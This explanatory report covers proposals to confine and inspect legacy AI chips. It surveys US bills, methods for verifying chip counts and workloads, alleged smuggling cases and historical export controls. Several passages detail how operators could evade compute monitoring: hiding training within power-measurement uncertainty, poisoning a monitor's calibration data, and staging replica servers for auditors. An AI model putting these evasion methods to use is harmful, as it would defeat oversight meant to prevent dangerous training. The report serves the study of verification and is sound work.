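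The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use, through the internet or cloud services, of items covered by the export rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Those rules already cover goods located in the United States, so the bill might let BIS control foreign use of chips that have never left the country.

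The bill would go further toward confinement than its title suggests, because BIS could restrict a chip's use without waiting for someone to ship or resell it. If the American university with 64 H100s let a collaborator in Beijing log in, it might need a licence, depending on what BIS decided to regulate. If all its users were American, it would have no obligations to BIS. The bill would not give inspectors grounds to visit the site in either case.

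The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, supports the bill because current controls do not clearly cover rented chips. Its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends that the Senate broaden the definition of cloud infrastructure in its version, which the group considers too narrow. This seems sensible, since customers whom BIS wanted to exclude could otherwise look for a rental arrangement just outside the definition. The law firm Latham & Watkins is more guarded and writes of a "perceived" loophole. It advises cloud providers and their customers to work out in advance how the change would affect them.

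Know-your-customer duties for cloud companies are also uneven. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs by those customers, but the Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. The duties in the January and November 2026 export rules apply to particular exports and to customers with ties to particular countries, and neither rule requires a US cloud company to find out what an American customer is training.

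### The Chip Security Act and the defense bill

Congress may soon add a form of site inspection. The Chip Security Act would accept audits at the "end-user's approved destination" as one way of securing exported chips. Each chip would in effect have an approved address, where an auditor could check whether it had arrived and stayed.

The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted methods, however, so it could rely on signals from the chips and never send an auditor. It would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an earlier version set a faster timeline and that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. Advance notice would seriously weaken an audit meant to discover extra chips or banned training, because the owner could move a server or stop a job overnight. It would do less harm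 to an audit for missing chips, because an owner who had smuggled 64 H100s into China would have to get them back or find convincing substitutes.

The act covers only exports, re-exports and transfers, so it would do little about chips already abroad. On the most natural reading, an H100 installed in Malaysia in 2023 would need no audit until its owner sold or moved it. Regulators might try to read the act more broadly, and the final text may differ.

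The act's prospects looked good as of December 4. Senator Tim Scott's approval was the last needed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to Faisal. Congress has passed that defense bill every year for more than half a century. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. The Overwatch Act also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, so part of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do could become law even if that bill does not.

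Support for chip-export limits had been building for months. Reuters reported in November that lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip-export bills and that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on sales to China (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills now attached to the defense package, wants every exported chip tagged so officials can track where it goes.

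Some conservatives disagree, including Tiahrt (2026), who argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving out the chip measures to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia's position has apparently shifted. In 2025 it lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove an earlier chip measure from the defense bill. At a hearing on December 3, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the senator's bill and now seemed to favour it.

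On November 30, Nvidia also announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits. A supplier can sometimes impose conditions that an export rule cannot. If Nvidia applies this one to hardware it has already delivered, customers who need more chips will probably comply, even if they have no plans to export or transfer their old ones.

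### What a domestic duty would add

The table compares these measures with a duty to confine legacy chips inside the United States.

| Measure | What brings it into play | Effect on an H100 that is already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Data center validated end-user programme (2024) | A foreign data center applies for trusted status | None if the operator does not apply |
| China export conditions (January 2026) | A supplier seeks a licence for a sale to China | None |
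| Interim final rule (November 2026) | A company exports or transfers chips, or a foreign data center rents out more than about 760 H100s' worth of power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau | The operator needs a licence to begin or continue such rentals |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed by the House) | A foreign person uses a chip remotely | BIS could restrict foreign use, including of chips in the United States |
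| Chip Security Act (in defense bill talks) | Someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad | Probably none until the chip is moved or sold |
| Domestic confinement (no current law) | Someone owns or runs a legacy chip | The owner must register it, admit inspectors or move it to an approved operator |

In the last row, simply having the chips creates the duty. Export officials can refuse a sale if the buyer will not accept an audit or disclose its customers. The American university already has its 64 H100s, so a government that wants to inspect them or have them moved has no sale to refuse and would have to rely on penalties or payment.

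It would also need new legal authority. BIS based the November rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is poorly suited to regulating an American university's use of its own computers, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law. Inspections would also face constitutional limits. A foreign buyer can agree to site visits in exchange for chips, but the Supreme Court held in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) that officials generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business without consent. Courts have made exceptions for closely regulated industries such as gun dealing, and Congress could try to add AI data centers to that category, but judges might not accept this for computers in a university basement.

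Officials would also have to stop assuming that American operators are safe. Under the November rule, having a US headquarters can exempt an operator from needing a licence in five countries. This is reasonable if the worry is that chips will end up with the Chinese military, but it makes no sense for a dangerous training run, which an American company is at least as able to carry out as a foreign one.

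To avoid some of these problems, a government could borrow from the export rules and require anyone buying new AI chips to declare their old ones and accept inspection of both. BIS is similarly using future chip supply to pressure data centers with Chinese customers. The requirement would soon cover large cloud companies, which buy new chips constantly, but it would cover the university only when it wanted to buy a ninth server.

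## What can inspectors establish at a data center?

Suppose a government has the legal power it needs, and inspectors arrive at the university's basement or at a site with 10,000 H100s. They will want to know whether the declared chips are there, whether any have been added or removed without a record, and whether the chips are doing only permitted work. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they may have to make sure the chips are off.

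Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow continuous monitoring on site. The Coalition Technical Body could choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, operators' declarations of their workloads, and re-runs of some declared work. It could also use on-chip mechanisms, but legacy chips have none that outsiders can trust, so the Body would have to rely mostly on the other methods.

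### Are the declared chips there?

Counting chips requires access but no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start immediately by sending inspectors to count chips and put up cameras. The inspectors would compare the serial numbers they find with those in the register. At the university they could check all eight servers.

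A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 eight-chip servers, so inspectors would probably check a random sample. If 5% of the servers don't match the inventory, the chance that 60 randomly chosen servers all match is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so checking 60 servers finds at least one false entry with about 95% probability. A site ten times larger would need about the same sample size, because the result depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the total number of servers.

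However, 5% of this site's chips is about 500, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 23 days. If the operator had removed only eight servers, the same 60 checks would have about a 32% chance of finding a gap. Inspectors would need to check about 390 servers to raise that chance to 95%.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors can tell a working server from a substitute. A serial number is weak evidence, because someone can copy a label or put dead chips in a genuine case. If inspectors recognised only half of the substitutes they examined, the 95% chance would fall to 78%.

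Inspectors could do better by giving the server a calculation to perform. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that different Nvidia chip models leave different rounding errors in their results, while two chips of the same model leave identical ones. Errors that match an H100's are therefore evidence that the server contains an H100. But Cankaya also reproduced these errors in software on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would have to time the test to catch the slower software. They would also have to unplug the server from the network, in case an H100 elsewhere was supplying the answers. The test also cannot distinguish one H100 from another, so an operator with time to prepare could move the same genuine server from rack to rack ahead of the inspectors.

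### Has anything come in or gone out?

An inventory can be out of date the next day. To keep it accurate, inspectors could put cameras at the entrances, seal the racks and watch any approved transfer. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack, but technicians have to open racks to replace faulty parts. They could swap a chip during any repair, so someone would have to attend the repair or review the footage. Checking vehicles is not enough, because a single H100 fits in a backpack.

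Chips added without being recorded matter as much as chips removed. An operator could install extra chips among the declared ones, where the building already has power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with a facility of about 10 megawatts, so adding 64 would raise consumption by only about 0.6%. Inspectors would be more likely to find the extra chips by walking the aisles and tracing cables than by reading the building's electricity meter.

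A secret training run produces a file, which can leave the data center without any hardware moving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between the chips and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the original data, which would go to a secure facility for checking. A separate gateway would remove messages hidden in the timing of signals or in the headers of data packets.

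The design uses passive optical splitters and avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust, which makes it attractive to rival governments. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would monitor only the tapped cables, so guards would still have to stop people from carrying out storage drives.

### Can inspectors account for the chips' time?

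Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing just from knowing where they are. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that inspections could detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs, which would probably require new rules for hardware. For older chips, the nearest substitute is a log that the operator keeps and inspectors check.

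The operator would declare which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. Inspectors would try to show that the remaining chip time was too short for a banned run, which is called compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speeds assumed throughout, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's chip-hours, or more than 99.6% at a site with 100,000 chips.

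The university's 64 chips can supply only 46,080 chip-hours a month, so inspectors could rule out a run of that size within a month without a log. But a run of 10²² FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft, takes about 2,800 chip-hours, or 6% of the university's monthly capacity.

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter may give inspectors an independent check on a site's computation. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating computation from energy use, but they warn that this may reveal only large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much computation an operator could hide on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding data. An operator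 can therefore do its declared work with little energy, let inspectors assume that it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

Confirming that the declared work used 16-bit numbers narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit work can cost as little as 0.51, so the worst case for a chip that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work is as follows:

- Energy that each declared operation frees for hidden ones: (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14 operations
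- Energy freed by uncertainty about the chip's idle power: enough for 0.26 of the chip's full capacity
- Total hidden work that the energy allows: 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16 times full capacity
- Total hidden work that the time allows: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times full capacity, because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast

In principle, then, the chip could do more hidden work than its normal capacity without using excessive electricity. This is an upper limit that perhaps no single job can reach. But in a trial attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

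The limit falls to 34% if inspectors repeat the declared work to measure its energy use and also know the chip's clock speed, but they have no ready-to-use method for determining that speed. It falls to 5.9% if they also make assumptions about the chip's idle power and assume that the hidden work uses as much energy as a realistic language model. These figures are for one A100, and nobody has tested whether they apply to a whole data center. If they did, 5.9% of a site with 10,000 H100s could still complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 20 days.

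### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Inspectors can test the operator's log by choosing some jobs, obtaining the model, code and data, and re-running each one on their own machines. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for servers if a re-run reliably exposes a false entry.

Rounding complicates this. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips change the order depending on how they divide up a job. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an operator could use the tolerance to hide messages in the outputs, or to process unreported requests alongside the declared ones and blame the discrepancy on rounding.

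Cankaya found that inspectors often need no tolerance for differences between runs. With widely used inference software, repeated runs matched bit for bit when they used the same chip model, software versions, number format, division of work among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changed while the model was running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Some software for models stored in compressed integer formats was an exception, because it added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Inspectors could ban that software at declared sites.

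Training is harder to repeat exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that rounding differences build up over a repeated segment of training, so longer segments match the original less closely. Using shorter segments reduces the mismatch, but the operator must then record fingerprints of its work more often, which slows training.

A perfect match proves that the declared work is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. The operator might have finished a job in six hours, logged ten, and used the other four for undeclared work. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how long each job should take on that cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating these times as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run.

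### Recognising training from its power use

Inspectors might not need to account for every operation if they could recognise training from outside the chip. A training step consists of a forward pass that makes predictions, a backward pass that calculates corrections to the model, and an update that applies them. Inference involves only the forward pass.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a close relative of the H100. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights, which is limited by memory speed and draws less power than the rest of the training step. Disguised training was hardest to detect when it changed only a small part of the model and mixed these brief updates with ordinary inference. They caught most of these cases by adding a rule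 based on the dip in power during an update.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses counters that Nvidia chips already have for power, temperature, memory use and other activity to detect hidden training. The method is cheap and works on legacy chips, but an operator who controls the machine can falsify the readings. It would therefore be much better suited to a licensed cloud company checking its customers than to an inspector checking the cloud company.

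Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor on the current drawn by an H200 while it was idle or running inference, then hid 188 episodes of training in later recordings. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It was trained without examples of cheating, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every disguise. But Kimpson did not test it against the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had found hardest to detect, or against an operator who adapted to the monitor.

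The operator could also sabotage the original recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days because a chip's behaviour varies, and test the monitor with training they had hidden themselves.

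All these methods need equipment or software at each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead simulated a single meter for an entire facility. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the facility's power use rises and falls at the same pace. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow this rhythm even if the rhythm drifts. Of eight ways to disguise training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

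| Experiment | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters built into the chip | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 1,610 five-second recordings of an H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with the added rule |
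| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | 23.4 hours of an H200 running a small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the facility | Simulated power data | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

These error rates would produce many false alarms at the scale of a data center. If 10,000 chips were all doing honest inference, a 3.06% false-positive rate would flag about 300 of them. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on one chip would become more than 1,100 an hour across the site, although a single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could respond only when many chips trigger alarms together. This should work for a large training run but might miss one on 64 chips.

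The facility meter is the most practical option for legacy hardware because installing it does not involve opening a server. But it is the only one of the four that its designers have tested solely in simulation. It would detect any load with a similar rhythm, so an alarm would justify investigating but would not prove a violation.

### Limiting the network

Inspectors could make training impractical by limiting the speed of connections between chips, rather than trying to recognise training when it happens. When many chips train a model together, they normally have to share their corrections after every step. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, produces 140 gigabytes of corrections per step. Sending these over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, while the step itself may take a second. Inference sends mostly text in and out, at a few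 bytes per word, so the same connection could serve many users.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to everything else. The group could run a large model efficiently but could not usefully join other groups to train one. Inspectors could enforce the limit on outside connections by controlling the cables, without seeing the operator's code. This makes the method one of the more promising ones for older chips.

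However, the groups must be small. By the arithmetic used earlier, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 91 days. A limit like this would stop a frontier training run but would not enforce the MIRI threshold unless inspectors used much smaller groups or added another check. Smaller groups would be less useful for inference, because the largest models do not fit on a few chips.

Newer training methods also weaken the limit. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately for about 500 steps before they share results. In the example above, the groups would work for 500 seconds and then spend 19 minutes communicating. Training would take about three times as long as on a fast network, instead of more than 1,000 times as long. An operator might accept that delay. Inspectors could slow the connection further, but at some point that would interfere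 with ordinary inference, especially for images and video.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their bandwidth argument depends on the algorithms of 2025. Their treaty would restrict research into training methods that work across scattered sites. This restriction might slow progress, but it would not remove methods already published.

### Why harmful inference is harder to recognise

Large-scale training takes a great deal of computation, usually lasts for weeks and has a distinctive pattern of activity. Harmful inference may have none of these features. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is helping someone design a biological weapon or helping a student with chemistry. The harm lies in the content of the question and the answer, so inspectors are unlikely to be able to tell the two uses apart from power or network readings.

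Re-running a job can confirm that a particular model gave a particular answer, but someone still has to judge whether the answer was dangerous, either by reading users' conversations or by trusting another AI system to read them. A user can also split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless individually.

AI companies already screen conversations for some kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this screening is or whether it would remain reliable as models improved. In August 2025 they thought the problem was manageable, because it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that judgement needs revisiting. If running an existing model can advance dangerous AI research, proving that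 a site does no training addresses only part of the concern.

### Making sure the chips are off

Shutdown, Article VII's fallback when other checks are not good enough, is much easier to verify than permitted use. Inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the connection and monitor it for current. They do not need to search code or data for disguised training, because a chip without power cannot train a model.

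Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator who has gathered all the chips in one facility can cut their power from a single point. They are less sure about methods that would let the chips keep running. Their analysis excludes older chips without built-in security, and they leave open whether external sensors could cover all of them. For these older chips, shutdown may therefore be the only part of the proposal that inspectors could rely on today.

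Inspectors would still have to guard switched-off chips, since an owner could remove them and switch them on elsewhere. Shutting down an entire building would also interrupt any ordinary computing in it. If only some racks were off, inspectors would have to monitor each rack's power supply and check for cables from neighbouring racks.

### What inspectors would see

The most informative checks are also the most intrusive. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft would give the technical body's staff access to all the training code and data, which could include a company's most valuable trade secrets, patients' medical records or classified documents. Re-running inference could expose users' private conversations. Inspectors from a rival country might learn a lot just by looking at how a company arranges its machines.

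Scher and colleagues propose supervising access to training data, recording who views it, and forbidding inspectors from removing data or storage devices. These rules would help prevent careless copying, but they can't stop an expert from remembering an important idea.

A more ambitious proposal would keep people away from the data altogether. The operator would send the selected jobs to a cluster that both sides had inspected and secured, and the cluster would report only whether the results matched. Cankaya's exact matching would help because nobody would have to examine the outputs to decide whether a small difference was innocent. But both sides would have to trust the cluster completely, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Baker and colleagues think it will probably be possible to evade technical checks of this kind until researchers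 make substantial progress. In the meantime, they note, governments could interview staff and protect whistleblowers with relatively little preparation. These methods expose less data, but they depend on someone being willing to talk.

External sensors also reveal less than direct access, but they can still expose sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even users' text, so a probe that takes 10 million readings a second could also be used for spying. Their own method worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so a treaty could limit how often the probe takes them. The facility meter takes two readings a second and should reveal far less.

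Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. Under Article VII, they could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, although the technical body would still have to confirm that they were not doing banned AI work. Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might think this unfair. Inspectors would also have the least physical access to the sites where a rival government would most expect a secret project.

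## How have earlier site-based controls worked?

US export officials, chip suppliers and server makers already visit some sites to check whether foreign buyers still have the AI chips they bought, but some of the largest suspected diversions involve sites that had been inspected. Governments have more experience guarding exported supercomputers, registering laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, and limiting chemical weapons agents to a few declared facilities.

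### Replica servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, then passed servers on to customers in China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

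The manufacturer's compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that the group set out some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December.

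Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, 2026).

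If the allegations are true, having a few servers run a calculation would have worked better than a long count. If half of the 2,107 servers had been replicas, switching on five at random would have had a 97% chance of exposing at least one. But an eight-chip server needs roughly 8 to 10 kilowatts, which a storage warehouse may not have to spare. An authority could avoid this problem by refusing to count boxed servers as verified until their owner installs them at a declared site.

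The manufacturer's staff had apparently become suspicious well before the Commerce inspection. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes allegations that the compliance team put holds on shipments as the buyer's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make the buyer appear to have enough data center space. An auditor employed by the seller has a conflict of interest, because an honest report may lose the seller a very large customer. A licensed cloud company would face the same conflict when checking its clients.

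Surveillance cameras at the warehouse recorded people preparing the replicas, and the recordings are now part of the case. Inspectors with a live feed from those cameras might have stopped the deception before their visit.

Nvidia told Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, that enforcement is "rigorous and effective" and that the company does not service or support diverted systems. Losing support makes a diverted server less valuable, but buyers in China were allegedly still willing to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth.

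### A disputed report of dismantled data centers

In December 2025, the technology news site The Information, citing six unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, shell companies set up working data centers in Southeast Asia and let contractors for server makers inspect them. Smugglers then allegedly took the sites apart and moved the servers to China.

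Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursues any tip it receives. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* gave similar accounts, but both relied on The Information, so neither is independent confirmation. The report is plausible because eight-chip servers are fairly easy to move, but nobody has publicly shown that the smuggling happened.

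To prevent the later move, someone would have had to keep watching the chips after the visit. Better tests during the visit would not have helped, because the contractors would have found genuine chips, correctly installed and running, and their reports would have been accurate when written.

### The shortfall at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was reportedly Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That leaves roughly 50,000 GPUs, or 37%, unaccounted for.

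Many of the missing chips appear to be newer and faster than the H100, so Epoch AI, a research group, puts the gap at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds assumed earlier, a cluster of that size could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about two and a half hours.

The gap between the two inventories does not prove smuggling, because some of the chips may have been in storage, in transit, or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's own model includes the possibility that none of them went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* noted in December 2025 that Nvidia had said it found no evidence of diversion.

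In late 2024, BIS inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site and reportedly found servers still in shipping crates when they should have been running (Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*). Commerce had opened an investigation that year, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The visit may have helped stop later sales, but it did not account for the chips already delivered.

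The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November 2026 and that Singapore's prime minister said his country's own investigation would continue. Singaporean police concluded in February that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and cooperated with US inspections. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

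The census should have existed from the start. If Megaspeed had needed to register each chip on arrival and report every move, officials could have compared its imports with its inventory each month. They could also have compared that inventory with the electricity supply at its data centers, because a company that buys far more chips than it can power should have to explain where the rest are.

### One visit or continuous custody

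The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for about 89% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged or suspected diversions. Inspectors or auditors had visited sites in both cases. This is a poor record, but the sample is biased because successful inspections rarely make the news, and nobody knows how many buyers kept their chips because they expected a visit.

Even so, the cases are strong evidence against relying on occasional visits. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, calls for meaningful checks on users after a sale and for companies to treat compliance as an ongoing duty. Continuous custody would go further by keeping an unbroken record of where each chip has been. Seals, cameras and notice of transfers could provide much of that record, if the people reviewing it do not work for the chips' owner.

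BIS has too few people to keep chips under continuous custody itself. In 2024, it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, who also checked other controlled goods, and a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Staffing a post day and night takes about five people, so a dozen officers could permanently watch two data centers. BIS has since sought more enforcement staff, but even doubling the number of officers would add only two or three sites. Continuous custody would therefore have to rely on remote cameras and on inspectors from host governments or independent firms. It would also be much easier at ten large sites than at a thousand small ones, which is one of the better arguments for moving chips to fewer sites.

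### Guarding exported supercomputers

The US government once required much closer supervision of computers than it does of AI chips today. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all of the world's supercomputers, and their governments coordinated security conditions for exporting them. Officials worried that buyers would use the machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

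US export regulations listed the conditions officials could impose on a computer's export. The buyer could use the computer only for approved activities and could not move it or change its users without permission. Security staff had to supervise it around the clock, check the usage logs every day and decide whether each user was acceptable. They could inspect a program before it ran, suspend a job and examine the results. The manufacturer had to station representatives at the site or keep them readily available to guide the security staff. The buyer also had to admit US officials for inspections.

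In the late 1980s, India bought a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The US government had refused to sell it a more powerful model and approved a smaller one, with restrictions on its use. Reading a program might not have revealed its purpose, because weather models and simulations of nuclear explosions both calculate how fluids move. India also set up a centre to build its own supercomputers, and the centre unveiled its first machine in 1991. Confining Nvidia chips today would give buyers a similar reason to turn to Huawei.

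In the mid-1980s, officials also pressed American universities to keep Soviet-bloc researchers off their supercomputers. The universities objected to policing their visitors for the government. The university with 64 H100s might similarly object to checking its users today.

The limits weakened because ordinary computers improved. Regulators measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and had to raise their thresholds repeatedly.

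| Year | Threshold in MTOPS | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Which machines counted as supercomputers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Which machines counted as supercomputers |
| 1996 | 7,000 | When civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India needed a licence |
| 2000 | 28,000 | When buyers in those countries needed a licence |
| 2001 | 85,000 | When buyers in those countries needed a licence |
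| 2002 | 190,000 | When buyers in those countries needed a licence |

The thresholds came from different rules and are not strictly comparable, but the last is nearly 1,000 times the first. A single H100 has more than 100 times the performance of the 2002 threshold, even in the slower 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use.

*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of US controls on high-performance computers, argued that a government could control only computers with certain practical features. Large, expensive machines that the manufacturer installed and maintained were easy to track, but small ones that dealers sold in large numbers were harder, especially if owners could upgrade them or link them to others without help.

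In late 1997, Congress required officials to verify, after shipment, every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a long list of countries. Two years later, Apple released a desktop computer that exceeded that speed and advertised it as a supercomputer. Inspectors would have had to track machines that anyone could buy in a shop. They also needed the host government's consent, and China did not agree to a procedure for such visits until 1998.

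Some violations came to light anyway. In 1997, the US government secured the return of an American computer that had reached a Chinese military institute. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But a buyer could also stay within the rules by buying several smaller machines and linking them, which became much easier during the 1990s.

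The guarded computer room is a useful model for a large data center, where staff could also control access and keep logs. It is far less practical for scattered chips. Only a few hundred supercomputers existed in the late 1980s, and many weighed several tons. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and a few people can carry a server that holds eight H100s.

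A rule limited to legacy chips would avoid part of the erosion. If all new chips had reliable built-in controls, the number of legacy chips would only shrink. The MIRI draft's fixed threshold also covers new chips, so once an ordinary gaming computer matches an H100, 17 of them in one place would count as a covered cluster. In the 1990s, officials responded to similar advances by raising the limit. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training could not safely raise its threshold while algorithms were improving.

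### Pathogens in registered laboratories

The US select agent programme is a closer legal match. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the government considers especially dangerous, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. Under a 1996 law, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received select agents. After anthrax spores posted to journalists and senators killed five people in autumn 2001, Congress required everyone who possessed select agents to register.

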